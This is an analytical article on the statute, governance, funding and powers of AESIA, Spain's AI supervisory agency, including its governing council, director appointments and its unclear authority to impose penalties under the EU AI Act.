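# AESIA's statute: Royal Decree 729/2023 and the governance of Spain's AI supervisory agency

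## How Royal Decree 729/2023 created AESIA as a state agency

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) is the Spanish public body that supervises artificial intelligence. It checks AI systems against European and national rules, inspects and penalises where those rules give it the power, and advises companies, public offices and citizens. It is based in A Coruña, in north-west Spain. According to AESIA's *Información Institucional*, it belongs to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service through that ministry's Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. The Spanish government approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023 by Royal Decree 729/2023. The statute's 51 articles set out what the agency is, who runs it and where its money comes from.

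Most of the rules AESIA has to enforce come from the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, puts duties on those who build or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and requires the makers of some others to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Member states do much of the enforcement, and each has to name its own authorities. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 (MAPFRE Global Risks, *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA*, 2026), eleven months after AESIA's statute. It reached general application only in August 2026, and with large gaps. New transparency duties started then, but protection against AI tools used in employment and migration had to wait (de la Serna, *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*, 2026).

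Spain had a supervisor on paper nearly a year before the AI Act became law. The preamble to the decree, published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, as *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), gives two reasons. One is the draft of the AI Act, which would have required each member state to choose a "national supervisory authority" to oversee the regulation's application, coordinate the country's tasks under it, serve as the single contact point for the European Commission and represent the country on a European AI board. The government wrote that it was preparing for those duties in advance, and it used the same argument to justify an urgent procedure. The draft was not binding, and the final Act has no "national supervisory authority". It instead requires at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority,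 which checks systems on sale or in use. AESIA's *Normativa de aplicación*, the agency's list of the laws that govern it, now describes AESIA as a market surveillance authority.

The other reason is European funding. The Recovery, Transformation and Resilience Plan is Spain's programme for spending the EU's post-pandemic funds, and its component 16 contains the National AI Strategy. According to the preamble, Spain was carrying out what that plan provided for when it created the agency.

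### Two laws and a decree

A royal decree is a regulation that the Council of Ministers (the cabinet) approves and the King signs. It ranks below laws, which come from parliament. The government can use a decree to organise a public body, assign tasks within it and set its staff and budget rules, and can later change all of that without a vote in parliament. It cannot use one to contradict a law or to create offences and fines. It also cannot create a public body by decree alone, because article 91 of Law 40/2015, the general law on Spain's public sector, requires a law for that.

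Two laws preceded the decree. The first, Law 22/2021 of 28 December, was the state budget for 2022. Its additional provision 130 authorised the government to promote a law creating an AI supervision agency, which would be a state agency with legal personality, its own assets, autonomy in its management and administrative powers. The government did not need this authorisation, since it can send parliament a bill at any time. Under the provision, the agency would also act with full independence, a phrase that AESIA and the Women's Institute repeated in their cooperation agreement of April 2026, BOE's *Convenio entre la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA)* (2026). The second law, Law 28/2022 of 21 December on start-up companies, came a year later and provided for the agency's creation in its additional provision 7.

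On 13 June 2023 the Council of Ministers agreed to process the decree under the urgent administrative procedure. It approved the text on 22 August, on a joint proposal from the finance minister and the minister for economic affairs and digital transformation, and in line with the opinion of the Council of State, the government's senior advisory body. The decree appeared in the gazette on 2 September and came into force on 3 September, under its third final provision.

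Official sources disagree on whether Law 28/2022 or Royal Decree 729/2023 created AESIA. The agency's own list of laws credits the 2022 law, as does a ministry order of July 2025. The decree's single article, however, uses the words "se crea" ("is hereby created") and treats the law as an authorisation. If the law only authorised the agency's creation, then the decree created it, which article 91 does not allow. The better reading is the agency's, that the law created AESIA and the decree gave it organs, tasks and an address. Under the decree's first additional provision, the agency would start to function only when its Governing Council first met, within three months of the decree's entry into force.

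The two steps are routine. Parliament created the State Public Health Agency by Law 7/2025 of 28 July and gave the government six months from the law's entry into force to approve a statute. BOE's *Real Decreto 1003/2026, de 18 de noviembre* (2026) approved it almost sixteen months after the law, whereas AESIA's statute took eight months. Changing such a statute is simpler. In June 2026, the government used one royal decree to amend the statutes of several state agencies, including those for aviation safety and railway safety (BOE, 2026).

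### What a state agency is

Article 1 of the statute makes AESIA a public-law entity under articles 108 bis to 108 sexies of Law 40/2015. BOE's *Orden PJC/917/2026, de 25 de agosto* (2026), a government order about another agency, recounts the history of the state agency category. Spain introduced it by a law of 2006, abolished it with Law 40/2015, and restored it through the budget for 2021, which added these articles to Law 40/2015. The revived category was barely a year old when parliament first chose it for AESIA.

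As a state agency, AESIA has legal personality, so it can sign contracts, employ people and go to court in its own name. It has its own assets, separate from those of the state, although the state can also lend it property (article 45). It has autonomy in its management. It can also exercise administrative powers, which means it can take decisions that bind others without first asking a judge. Article 6 grants it every such power that its purposes require, except expropriation. A table on legal forms in AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), the agency's founding memorandum and first action plan, adds a second exception, regulatory power. The statute itself provides only for internal rules (article 9).

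Article 2 places the agency's seat in La Terraza, a building that the city of A Coruña ceded. The Council of Ministers had chosen A Coruña in December 2022 from among the candidates to host the agency. Staff began working in the building in February 2025, according to esmartcity.es (2025).

Spanish law has another form for supervisors, the independent administrative authority, such as the data protection agency (AEPD). These authorities also have legal personality, but the law protects them from government instructions. A state agency manages its own resources to carry out policies that the government sets, and article 1 ties AESIA's powers to "programmes" of that kind.

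The action plan's annex on the alternatives that the government weighed does little to explain why it did not choose an independent authority. Its table compares the state agency with a public business entity, a state-owned company and an ordinary ministry unit using the relaxed rules for recovery funds, but omits an independent authority. The annex favours the state agency for its agility and flexibility, and counts among the main reasons the need to spend a large volume of recovery money within EU deadlines. The benefits it lists include a "common technological model" and the sustainability of digital services, which are odd aims for a supervisor. One cell of the table even mentions the SGAD, the government's secretariat for digital administration. It looks as if the drafters reused an analysis made for a different agency. The published reasoning is about managing projects and does not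 address who should be able to give orders to an AI supervisor.

AESIA may not remain a state agency, because a government bill of June 2026 would change its legal form. The bill's prospects are hard to judge, since Spain was still waiting for a new government on 4 December 2026, according to El Español's *Lucena se acerca al PP para seguir en Aena* (2026).

### How far the autonomy reaches

Article 8 defines autonomy as the agency's capacity to manage the means at its disposal to reach the objectives it has committed to. The statute leaves both the means and the objectives to a management contract.

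The contract runs for four years and governs the agency's activity and its financial relations with the state (article 39). It is a contract only in name, since the director drafts it, the Governing Council debates it, and two ministries approve it by joint order. Under article 40 it must contain at least the objectives and the indicators for measuring them, a ceiling on staff, the people and money that the state will contribute, and a procedure for covering deficits. It also makes managers accountable for results and ties the total available for performance pay to how far the agency meets its targets (articles 35 and 40). If an annual adjustment changes the expected results, the parties must amend the contract itself (article 41).

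The ministries have three months to approve a proposed contract. If they miss that deadline, the previous contract stays in force under article 39. The first contract has no predecessor, so the decree includes a transitional provision. Until that contract is in place, AESIA works under its initial action plan, and its officials' performance pay follows the ministry's rules, with prior authorisation from the finance ministry. The Governing Council was to approve a proposal for the first contract within three months of its first meeting.

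No ministry appears to have published an order approving that first contract by early December 2026. AESIA would not be the only agency in this position. The Spanish development agency, AECID, had a one-year contract in 2009. Its proposal for 2014 to 2017 was never approved, in part because Law 40/2015 repealed the law it was based on, and the order of August 2026 approved a contract for 2026 to 2029. A state agency can evidently keep operating, if with difficulty, without its central document. But without a contract, AESIA lacks the multi-year commitment on staff and money that is supposed to distinguish a state agency from a department of the ministry.

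Under the ordinary procedure in article 47, the Governing Council approves a draft budget each year and sends it to AESIA's ministry, which passes it to the finance ministry. The draft then goes into the general state budget, which goes to the Council of Ministers and to parliament. Once parliament approves the budget, the overall total is binding, but the split between most headings is only an estimate, so the director can move money between them. The main exception is staff costs, whose total is a hard limit. The director can also use certain unspent funds for extra spending, and must inform the Control Committee, a group drawn from the Governing Council.

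All of this requires AESIA to have its own budget. Under the first transitional provision, the ministry pays until a law gives the agency one, and in July 2025 the ministry confirmed in BOE's *Orden TDF/774/2025, de 11 de julio* (2025) that this was still the case. The most recent state budget law dated from December 2022, before the statute. In the order, the minister delegated to AESIA's director the power to spend from the ministry's credits, with a limit of 4 million euros for those of the Secretariat of State and the same limit for those of the undersecretariat. The stated aim was to give the agency managerial autonomy in the meantime. Legally, however, each decision made under the delegation counts as that of whoever delegated the power. Nearly two years after the decree, AESIA was therefore spending money in the ministry's name, despite having its own legal personality.

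AESIA's funding is small. Its action plan estimated spending at 1.45 million euros for the rest of 2023 and exactly 5 million for 2024, with 2,508,181 euros for staff and 2,491,819 for everything else. The 2024 total matches an item for "supervision of artificial intelligence" in the 2023 state budget, which suggests that the estimate was fitted to the money available. The latest official figures cover future commitments, not a whole budget. In August 2026 the Council of Ministers had to raise the legal limits on what AESIA may commit for later years, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). The new limits allow total commitments of 3.15 million euros in 2027 and 2.74 million in 2028. The largest new item is support for the agency's own management, at 2.25 million over three years, ahead of university chairs in AI at 2 million and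 a regulatory test environment at about 1.5 million, and the list also includes 55,000 euros for auxiliary services.

Article 44 allows AESIA to borrow only to cover temporary cash shortfalls, and the outstanding balance may not exceed 5% of its budget, which is 250,000 euros on a budget of 5 million. The agency may earn money from services, and under article 42 it may also accept sponsorship and donations from private entities. That article has no exception for companies whose systems the agency supervises, which seems a surprising omission.

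Under article 28, AESIA can employ both civil servants and people on ordinary labour contracts, but only civil servants may perform functions that directly or indirectly involve exercising public powers. An engineer on a labour contract can analyse a model in the laboratory, but a civil servant must carry out any inspection or impose any penalty that follows. Senior managers below the director must be career civil servants of the top grade (article 36). The agency keeps its own list of posts (article 33), but the finance ministry must approve its yearly hiring plan.

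The action plan foresaw 23 people in the first year and 41 from 2024 on, ten of them on labour contracts. The latest official figure comes from AESIA's *Resolución de la Dirección* (2026), in which the director published the list of successful candidates for 19 permanent contract posts on 1 July 2026. Those posts alone are nearly double the contract staff in the plan, which suggests a different mix of staff than planned. The competition opened in March 2025, so filling the posts took fifteen months. That is slow for an agency whose founders chose its legal form to make it agile.

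The state checks AESIA's spending mostly after the fact. According to the action plan, a state agency does not need prior approval for individual expenses. In exchange, the state comptroller (the Intervención General) keeps a delegate in the agency for permanent financial control and carries out public audits (article 50). The director draws up the accounts within three months of the end of the year, the comptroller audits them, and the Governing Council has until 30 June to approve them. The comptroller then sends them to the Court of Auditors, the external auditor of Spain's public sector (article 49). Article 50 also provides for a check on effectiveness, in which the ministry monitors the management contract to compare AESIA's results with its objectives. Without an approved contract, the ministry can measure results only against the initial action plan, which AESIA wrote for its own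 launch.

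## The governing bodies and how a director is appointed

Article 11 of the statute gives AESIA two governing bodies, the Presidency and the Governing Council, and places a Control Committee under the Council. It also lists four executive bodies: the Directorate, two sub-directorates and the General Secretariat. The text published by BOE shows no amendments, so the bodies are still those of 2023. BOE's *Real Decreto 466/2026, de 10 de junio* (2026) revised the statutes of four state agencies, but not AESIA's.

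| Body | Who fills it | Who appoints and removes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency | The Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI (article 12) | Nobody separately; the office comes with the government post | Represents the agency, chairs the Council, proposes the director (article 13) |
| Governing Council | The president and eight other voting members (article 15) | The digital minister appoints; the statute has no rule on removal | Approves accounts, draft budget, agreements and senior appointments (article 16) |
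| Control Committee | Three Council members (article 20) | The Council, on the president's proposal | Reports to the Council on money and results (article 21) |
| Directorate | The director (article 23) | The Council, on the president's proposal | Runs the agency day to day (article 24) |
| Two sub-directorates and the General Secretariat | One senior civil servant each | The Council, on the director's proposal | Technical work, supervision and common services (articles 25 to 27) |

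### The president and the Council

The government appoints a secretary of state, who becomes president of AESIA under article 12 without a separate appointment. Under article 13, the president is the agency's legal representative, calls and chairs the Council, signs agreements that bind the agency, issues guidelines, and proposes both the director and the members of the Control Committee. The president also submits the accounts to the Court of Auditors and sends the Council's yearly report on the agency's work to parliament through the ministry.

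Two of the president's duties are unclear because they refer to "the AIDA", which the statute never defines. Nobody has corrected this omission in three years. Under Article 13.i, the president exchanges information with regional AI authorities, in particular about the AIDA's activity. Under Article 13.j, the president attends the AIDA's meetings as the common representative of the Spanish state. The term probably means the planned European board on AI, since, according to the decree's preamble, the national supervisor was expected to represent Spain there.

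The Council's eight other voting members are the director, four representatives of the digital ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert in AI. The digital minister appoints them all, including the representatives of other ministries (article 15.2). Ministry representatives must hold at least the rank of deputy director-general. The agency's secretary general acts as secretary and, like anyone the president invites, can speak but not vote. When the president is absent, the highest-ranking member presides, with ties broken by seniority and then age.

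Article 16 reserves the larger institutional decisions for the Council. Besides its role in the management contract, the budget and the accounts, the Council proposes the yearly objectives and approves cooperation agreements and the list of posts. It also authorises loans, decides on lawsuits, and hires and dismisses the senior managers. Some of its decisions need a ministry's consent. The digital ministry must authorise the prices AESIA charges (article 16.1.o), and the finance ministry must give a favourable report before the agency rents or buys a building (article 16.1.q). The director, not the Council, decides on penalties in individual cases.

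### Counting the votes

The president belongs to the digital ministry's leadership, so the ministry has five of the nine votes even without the director's. Under article 18, decisions need only a majority of the members present or represented. If the ministry's members all attend and vote together, they can therefore pass anything within the Council's powers, even if everyone else objects.

The president also has a casting vote, so the president's side wins a tie. A tie is impossible when all nine people vote and no one abstains, so the casting vote matters mostly when members are absent. If one of the ministry's four representatives is absent without giving anyone a proxy, and the director, the two other ministries and the expert all vote against the president, the count is 4 to 4 and the president prevails. If two representatives are absent without proxies, the ministry loses by 3 to 4.

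The ministry can also hold a valid meeting on its own. Article 17 requires the president and the secretary, or their substitutes, plus a share of the eight other members, present or represented. On the first call, the share is half, or four members. On a second call, at least an hour later, it is a third, which rounds up to three. The president and the ministry's four representatives can therefore form a quorum on the first call if the secretary attends. On the second call, the smallest possible Council has four votes and the president breaks a 2–2 tie, so the president and one other member could appoint a director.

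The Council must meet at least every six months, on 48 hours' notice. Half of its eight members can also request a meeting. The director, the finance and industry representatives and the expert make up four, so together they could request a meeting that the ministry's representatives did not want. To win a vote there, they would still need one of the ministry's representatives to join them or two to stay away.

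### The Control Committee

The three members of the Control Committee choose their own chair, and the Council's secretary also serves as the committee's secretary. Article 20 bars anyone with management duties in the agency from membership, which rules out the director. That leaves seven candidates, four of them from the digital ministry, and the article does not prevent the president from proposing all three members from those four.

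Under article 21, the committee reviews the annual accounts and receives monthly figures on how the agency is spending its budget. It can propose remedies for weaknesses it finds, but it cannot block a payment or order a correction. A delegate of the state comptroller may attend and speak. The committee must report to the Council on the management contract at least every six months (article 21.b), but it only has to meet once a year (article 22). As long as AESIA has no approved contract, the committee has nothing to cover in those reports.

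### The director and the offices below

The director reports to the president (article 23). The director holds the rank of director-general, a senior political and managerial grade in Spanish ministries, and may not do any other work, paid or unpaid. Candidates need suitable qualifications, experience and skills, particularly in AI. The statute requires the managers one level down to be civil servants, but not the director.

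The director's tasks under article 24 include signing contracts, committing and paying expenses, heading and disciplining the staff, and drafting the accounts and the management contract. Article 24.1.w may matter most. It gives the director every function of the agency that no provision expressly assigns to another body, so if a new law gives AESIA a task without saying who should perform it, the director does. The director can delegate some powers to subordinate offices, but not contracting, budget execution or discipline (article 24.3).

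Three offices depend on the director:

- The Sub-directorate for Reports and Testing Infrastructure (article 25) runs test environments for AI systems and examines AI projects in the public sector.
- The Sub-directorate for Certification, Trend Assessment, Coordination and Training (article 26) houses the department that supervises AI systems and investigates sanction cases.
- The General Secretariat (article 27) handles staff, money, legal affairs and general services, and coordinates the drafting of the management contract.

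The Council can define smaller units beneath them (article 19). It fills the three top posts on the director's proposal, and a specialised selection body may first put forward three candidates for each (article 36). On 9 October 2024, for example, the Council cited article 16.1.f when it appointed Juan Francisco Puentes Calvo to head the certification sub-directorate, a post the agency had advertised (BOE, 2024).

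The rule for replacing an absent director contains a mistake. Article 24.6 passes the job to the heads of the executive bodies "listed in articles 24, 25 and 26", in that order, but article 24 is about the director, and the three offices are in articles 25, 26 and 27. Read literally, the rule leaves out the secretary general, who was presumably meant to be third in line.

### What the president has delegated

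Article 14 allows the president, who is the secretary of state, to delegate powers to the director and to the General Secretariat. BOE's *Resolución de 25 de agosto de 2025* (2025) delegates a small part of the agency's legal representation to the director, who may now apply for AESIA's electronic certificate and arrange its access to official online platforms, but only that. The president can revoke the delegation at any time or take back a particular matter, and the director must report on how the power is used.

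The director does not need such permission in other matters. Three weeks later, in BOE's *Resolución de 16 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), the director set up AESIA's contracting board, which assists in awarding public contracts, and named its members. Article 24 gives the director both powers directly, whereas the spending powers in the ministry order of July 2025 came from the minister and concerned the ministry's money.

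### The first Council and the search for a director

The three-month deadline for the Council's first session fell in early December 2023. Under the first additional provision, the Council was also to appoint a director at that session.

The ministry announced the Council's members when Carme Artigas was secretary of state and therefore president. According to ESMARTCITY, a Spanish trade news site, they were:

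- Agustina Piedrabuena, an adviser at the digital ministry
- Aleida Alcaide García, deputy director for the coordination and monitoring of European funds
- Carlos Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez, deputy director-general for grants at the Secretariat of State
- Carlos Escudero Rivas, head of IT for the social security system
- María del Carmen García Roger, from the finance ministry
- María Jesús García Martín, from the industry ministry
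- Nuria Oliver, the outside expert, a computer scientist who directs the ELLIS Alicante research foundation

Escudero worked for the ministry of inclusion and social security, which has no seat on the Council. Since others had taken the finance and industry seats, he must have held one of the digital ministry's four. Article 15.1.b requires four people "representing" the ministry but does not say they must work there. So the ministry's five votes are a little less uniform than they appear on paper, although the digital minister still chose him.

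The exact date of the Council's first session is unclear, as is whether it met the deadline, but it did not appoint a director on the decree's schedule. According to the announcement, the Council would meet in the following weeks to decide the requirements and procedure for choosing one, and an open call would follow. Until the post was filled, the Council had eight votes, five of which belonged to the digital ministry.

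The call for candidates opened in April 2024. Applicants had until 9 May to submit an expression of interest, and a panel named by AESIA's president would assess each application, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2024). The president would then propose the chosen candidate to the Council. The statute requires only a proposal and a vote, so the open call was an extra step, and a sensible one for a new post with no obvious internal candidates.

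The search for a director-general drew 106 applications, from business and academia among other fields (ESMARTCITY, 2024). The criteria included leadership, legal knowledge, an ethical perspective and a network of contacts in business, institutions and universities (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General*, 2024). Contacts in business are a debatable asset in someone who will supervise businesses, but AESIA's founders also wanted the agency to promote the sector.

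On 12 June 2024 the Council appointed Ignacio (or Ignasi) Belda Reig as director, on the proposal of its president, by then María Teresa Ledo Turiel. The gazette published the decision two days later in BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024). The selection was fast, with the vote about five weeks after applications closed, but the appointment came six months after the date in the decree because the call had opened late.

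With Belda in place, all nine Council seats were filled. The Council first met in person in A Coruña on 14 February 2025, to review the agency's first months and set its objectives for the year, according to AESIA (2025). It met in the Casa de Veeduría, where the staff had just moved. La Terraza, the official seat, was still under renovation.

### From Belda to Gago

Belda stayed for almost nineteen months. On 18 December 2025 the Council ended his appointment at his own request, with effect from 6 January 2026, and appointed Alberto Gago Fernández from 7 January. The members present approved both decisions unanimously, on the proposal of María González Veracruz, who had succeeded Ledo as secretary of state and president. The first decision is in BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026), and the second is in a separate resolution of the same date, BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre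 de 2025* (2026). Had there been a gap between the two terms, article 23.4 would have kept Belda in office until his successor took over.

Gago came from the Secretariat of State, where he had spent four years as an adviser, in which his work included the creation of AESIA, and had then headed the Secretariat's office for the Spain Digital 2030 strategy and international affairs, according to AESIA (2025). Before that he worked on health policy and data law at the European Commission for eight years. He also helped negotiate the AI Act during Spain's presidency of the EU Council. His experience of AI is in policy and regulation, which article 23.3 appears to allow, since it requires aptitude in the field without specifying a discipline.

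AESIA's announcement presents his knowledge of the Secretariat of State as the main reason for choosing him. It mentions no open call, selection panel or rival candidates. The statute did not require a competition, whether or not one was held. The 2024 selection does not bind later presidents, who may hold a public competition or simply propose a name to the Council.

Under Article 16.1.e, the Council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal. The statute sets no fixed term for the director and lists no grounds for dismissal, so five votes can remove a director whenever the president proposes it, without any finding of misconduct or poor results. The only safeguard is that the president and the Council must both act, which offers little protection because the president and four of the other members represent the same ministry.

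AESIA's statute sets no term for the director and requires no consultation of experts on the appointment, although a state agency can have both. The State Research Agency, which funds science, replaced its director, Domènec Espriu Climent, in December 2024 because his term had ended, and its council first heard from the agency's scientific and technical committee (BOE's *Resolución de 26 de diciembre de 2024* (2024)).

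### The outside expert and the Advisory Council

The statute refers twice to an AI Advisory Council (Consejo Asesor de Inteligencia Artificial) that exists outside AESIA. It does not create an advisory council within the agency, though some descriptions say AESIA has its own. Under article 15.1.e, the Advisory Council and a standing committee on digitalisation jointly propose the expert member of the Governing Council, as they did with Oliver. Under article 26.c, one of AESIA's departments is to work closely with the Advisory Council's experts so that they can advise on the agency's initiatives, though their advice is not binding.

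The Governing Council can set up a working group of independent experts on a particular question, decide its scope and duration, and pay its members (article 16.1.k). The director can also create working groups (article 24.5), though that provision does not mention independent experts or pay.

It is unclear whether the AI Advisory Council still functions. In June 2024 the ministry launched an International AI Advisory Council, which first met in Madrid on 20 and 21 June and is to advise both the ministry and AESIA, according to ESMARTCITY (2024). Nothing shows that the new council replaced the old one or inherited its role in article 15. It is also unclear who holds the expert seat today. AESIA's account of the February 2025 meeting lists one unnamed AI expert among the members, so Oliver is the last known holder. If the original Advisory Council has lapsed, one of the two bodies that must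 jointly propose a successor no longer exists, which would complicate filling the next vacancy.

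## What AESIA may do, from voluntary certification to sanctions

Article 10 of the statute gives AESIA twelve functions. Ten concern promoting, studying or supporting AI. One is supervision, including penalties, and the last covers any tasks that future rules or changes in the technology may bring. By contrast, Article 4, on the agency's purpose, puts supervision first and makes AESIA responsible, within the central state's powers, for protecting privacy, equal treatment and other fundamental rights against the misuse of AI.

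### Promotion

The first function on the list is to promote test environments (article 10.1.a), where developers try out new systems under an authority's guidance and learn how to make them comply with the law. AESIA is also meant to help small companies and start-ups take part (article 25.a).

Under article 10.1.d, AESIA may create a voluntary certification scheme for private companies. A company whose system meets the standard gets a quality seal, and the director can award yearly prizes to seal holders (article 24.1.t). One stated aim of the scheme is to avoid over-regulation, which is unusual among a supervisor's duties.

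Training covers courses, public campaigns and practical guides, as well as technical help for judges who request it in AI disputes (article 26.d). AESIA also advises other governments. In September 2026 it received delegations from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña to share its experience of applying the AI Act, according to esRadio's *La Aesia recibe en La Coruña a delegaciones de Polonia y Lituania* (2026).

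AESIA's functions include supporting energy-efficient AI and the use of AI on environmental problems (article 10.1.b). The agency also supports AI designed with equality between women and men in mind, including impact assessments that look for gender and ethnic bias (article 10.1.c). Article 10.1.k requires it to apply a gender perspective when it designs and carries out its supervision.

The remaining functions on the list are less specific. AESIA is to stimulate the AI market (article 10.1.h), encourage cooperation between the state and business (article 10.1.i) and help carry out AI programmes (article 10.1.j). It may also help spend public funds (article 10.2).

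### Supervision, and the case for combining the two

Article 4.1 gives AESIA the functions of inspection, checking and sanction, along with any others that European rules assign to it. Under Article 10.1.k, AESIA supervises and penalises in accordance with those rules. The statute defines no offences and sets no fines.

In the preamble to BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), the government explained why AESIA combines promotion and supervision. It said that AI was changing fast and that the state needed both to control its risks and to encourage responsible innovation. On this view, promotion was partly a way to start supervising companies before the European rules arrived. Until then, AESIA would supervise them on a voluntary basis through its quality seals, and its guides would teach them about the coming rules.

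The government made a better argument three years later, in the memorandum to its AI bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). Test environments exist mainly to give developers legal certainty, so the advice developers get there must match the criteria supervisors later apply. The bill therefore lets only supervisory authorities create these environments. The argument is persuasive for test environments, because a developer gains little from one office's approval if another can fine it for the same design. But it does not justify having a supervisor stimulate the market or hand out prizes.

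Both certifying AI systems and sanctioning them creates a conflict of interest for AESIA. A fine over a certified system would discredit the agency's seal, so the agency has a reason to overlook the system's faults. AESIA's structure makes this worse because one department designs the certification scheme, proposes the prizewinners, supervises AI systems and investigates sanction cases (article 26.a). Another department of the same sub-directorate is to encourage studies that reflect the industry's view of national AI strategy (article 26.b). The government could move certification to a different sub-directorate, which would fix much of the problem without splitting the agency.

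CERMI, Spain's umbrella body for disability organisations, made a related criticism in July 2026. It argued that AI governance cannot rest only on ethical principles, general declarations or voluntary commitments, according to El Derecho's *El CERMI reclama que la futura ley de IA garantice los derechos* (2026). It wanted accessibility and non-discrimination to become binding duties that an authority could enforce, and it wanted disability organisations to have a role in AESIA's governance. It did not ask for promotion and supervision to be separated.

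### What health and labour authorities keep

Article 4.1 leaves two fields with the authorities that already had them:

- **Health.** The health ministry and the medicines agency keep their powers over medicines, medical devices and the assessment of new technologies for the public health service.
- **Labour.** The labour ministry and the Labour Inspectorate keep their powers to enforce employment and social security law in labour relations.

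Neither exception removes a whole sector from AESIA's supervision. If an employer uses software to allocate shifts, for example, AESIA checks whether the system meets the rules on AI, while the Labour Inspectorate checks whether the employer respects workers' rights. Under Law 12/2021, these include the right of workers' representatives to know the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. Both authorities could investigate the same software, and the statute's only provision for settling which goes first is a general duty to cooperate (article 5).

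The decree's fourth additional provision requires permanent channels of cooperation between AESIA and the defence ministry's AI bodies, but it reserves no power to the ministry. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Public and private systems

Under Article 26.a, AESIA can examine a public body's AI system on its own initiative and issue a binding report on whether the body may launch the system or keep using it. For private systems, it can issue only non-binding reports, favourable or unfavourable, and only until "the future AI rules" enter into force.

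Suppose a ministry uses an algorithm to select benefit claims for review, and a shop uses a similar one to flag suspicious orders. After an unfavourable report, the ministry would have to switch its system off, while the shop could keep using its own. This is probably because the government can organise its own administration by decree but needs a law to restrict a private business. For the same reason, AESIA's binding reports have a stronger legal basis when applied to a ministry than to a regional government or town council, which have their own powers of organisation. Article 26.a refers to public administrations in general and does not address this difference.

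Read literally, the time limit in article 26.a has prevented AESIA from issuing even non-binding reports on private systems since the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The drafters presumably expected real enforcement powers to replace the reports on that date. A more generous reading would let the reports continue until the AI Act's duties apply to the system in question, but the article refers to the Act's entry into force, not to when its duties apply.

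### The path of a sanction file

The statute sets out a route for penalties. For example, a company breaches one of the AI Act's transparency duties if it sells a customer-service chatbot without making clear to the public that the chatbot is a machine.

1. The Department of Certification, Instruction and Supervision investigates (article 26.a). It gathers the evidence and can propose corrective measures.
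2. The Legal and Institutional Relations Division, part of the General Secretariat, receives the file and assesses it (article 27.2.c). Spanish procedural law requires different bodies to investigate and to decide, and this is where the file changes hands.
3. The director decides whether to impose a penalty.
4. The company can challenge the decision in the administrative courts. Under article 9.3, the director's decisions exhaust the administrative route, so the company cannot appeal to the minister first.

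The third step is less clear than it should be. Article 27.2.c, which lists the Legal Division's own tasks, refers to the director's decision on the file and then to "the issue of a sanctioning decision, where appropriate". The more natural reading is that the division prepares the text and the director adopts it, especially given the director's residual powers under article 24.1.w, but the article could also be read as letting the division impose the penalty itself. The president and the Governing Council have no formal step in the process.

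What the route lacks is content. The statute does not tell the director which breaches to penalise or how large the fine should be.

### Whether AESIA can fine anyone today

AESIA has had full power since August 2025 to impose penalties of up to 35 million euros, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). The following provisions support this claim, but may not be enough to establish it. The AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply that month, with a fixed ceiling of 35 million euros for banned uses of AI. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and articles 4 and 10 of AESIA's statute give the agency the function of penalising under European rules.

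Article 99 of the AI Act sets ceilings for penalties but requires each member state to lay down its own penalty rules, which Spain has not done. In the memorandum to the 2026 bill, the government wrote that only a rule with the rank of law can define infringements, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. AESIA's statute is a decree, so on this view it cannot do so. Its preamble also states that it does not affect citizens' rights and duties in any way.

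The memorandum alone is not conclusive, because a government presenting a bill will call it necessary, but its reasoning matches the ordinary limit on what a Spanish decree can do. Under the law as it stood in early December 2026, AESIA had a procedure for penalties under the AI Act but no valid basis for imposing one, and a company it fined could cite the government's memorandum in court.

No AESIA fine appears to have been reported. The agency could still have imposed one, since the statute does not specifically require it to publish its penalties.

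Unlike AESIA, the data protection agency can rely on both European and Spanish data protection law. In October 2026 it issued formal warnings to two town councils over video surveillance projects with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). AESIA could in principle have examined the same projects under its statute, because they involved public bodies.

### What happened to the bill

The bill would have filled the gap. The Bureau of the Congress of Deputies, which manages the chamber's business, sent it to the economy committee on 8 June 2026 and set a 30 June deadline for amendments. CERMI was still sending its proposals to the parliamentary groups in late July, so the deadline had probably been extended.

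Then the parliamentary term ended and more than 300 pending initiatives lapsed, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), published on 5 October. The AI bill was almost certainly one of them. Pending bills lapse when Congress is dissolved, and this one had little chance of passing both chambers between late July and the start of October, a period that included the summer recess. The next government can present the same text again, but parliament would have to start over.

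### Which duties there are to enforce

The AI Act itself also changed over the summer. On 8 July 2026 the EU amended it by Regulation 2026/1744, the "AI Omnibus", which extended some deadlines and reduced administrative burdens, according to the digital ministry's *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026). In early December the position was roughly this:

- The bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025.
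- The transparency duties now apply, but the protections in employment and migration that de la Serna reported as postponed do not.
- The duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with is now softer. Muñoz-Gallego (2026), in *Artículo 4 del Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial*, reported that no course or certificate is enough on its own to prove compliance.
- The makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have duties too, but the European Commission enforces those.

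So even with the bill in force, AESIA would have had fairly little to enforce at first. It would have had to wait to enforce the rules on employment, one of the largest fields the bill assigned to it.

### How the bill would divide supervision

The bill remains the most detailed account of how the government wants to organise AI supervision. Article 5 divides this supervision among several market surveillance authorities. The memorandum justifies the division by the need for expertise in each field and, in some fields, for special guarantees of independence.

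| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and reading emotions at work or school; high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, education, employment and most essential services; transparency duties |
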